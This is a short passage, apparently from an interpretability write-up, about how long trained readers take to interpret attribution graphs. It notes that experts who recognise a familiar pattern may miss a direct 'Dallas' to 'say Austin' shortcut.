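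There is no good basis for estimating how many steps an expert can combine, because the number depends on which patterns the expert knows and how often they recur. Trained readers need one to two hours for a graph, which suggests that they build up an explanation piece by piece rather than taking it in at once. An expert who recognises a familiar pattern is also the most likely to stop looking, and could miss the arrow that runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".
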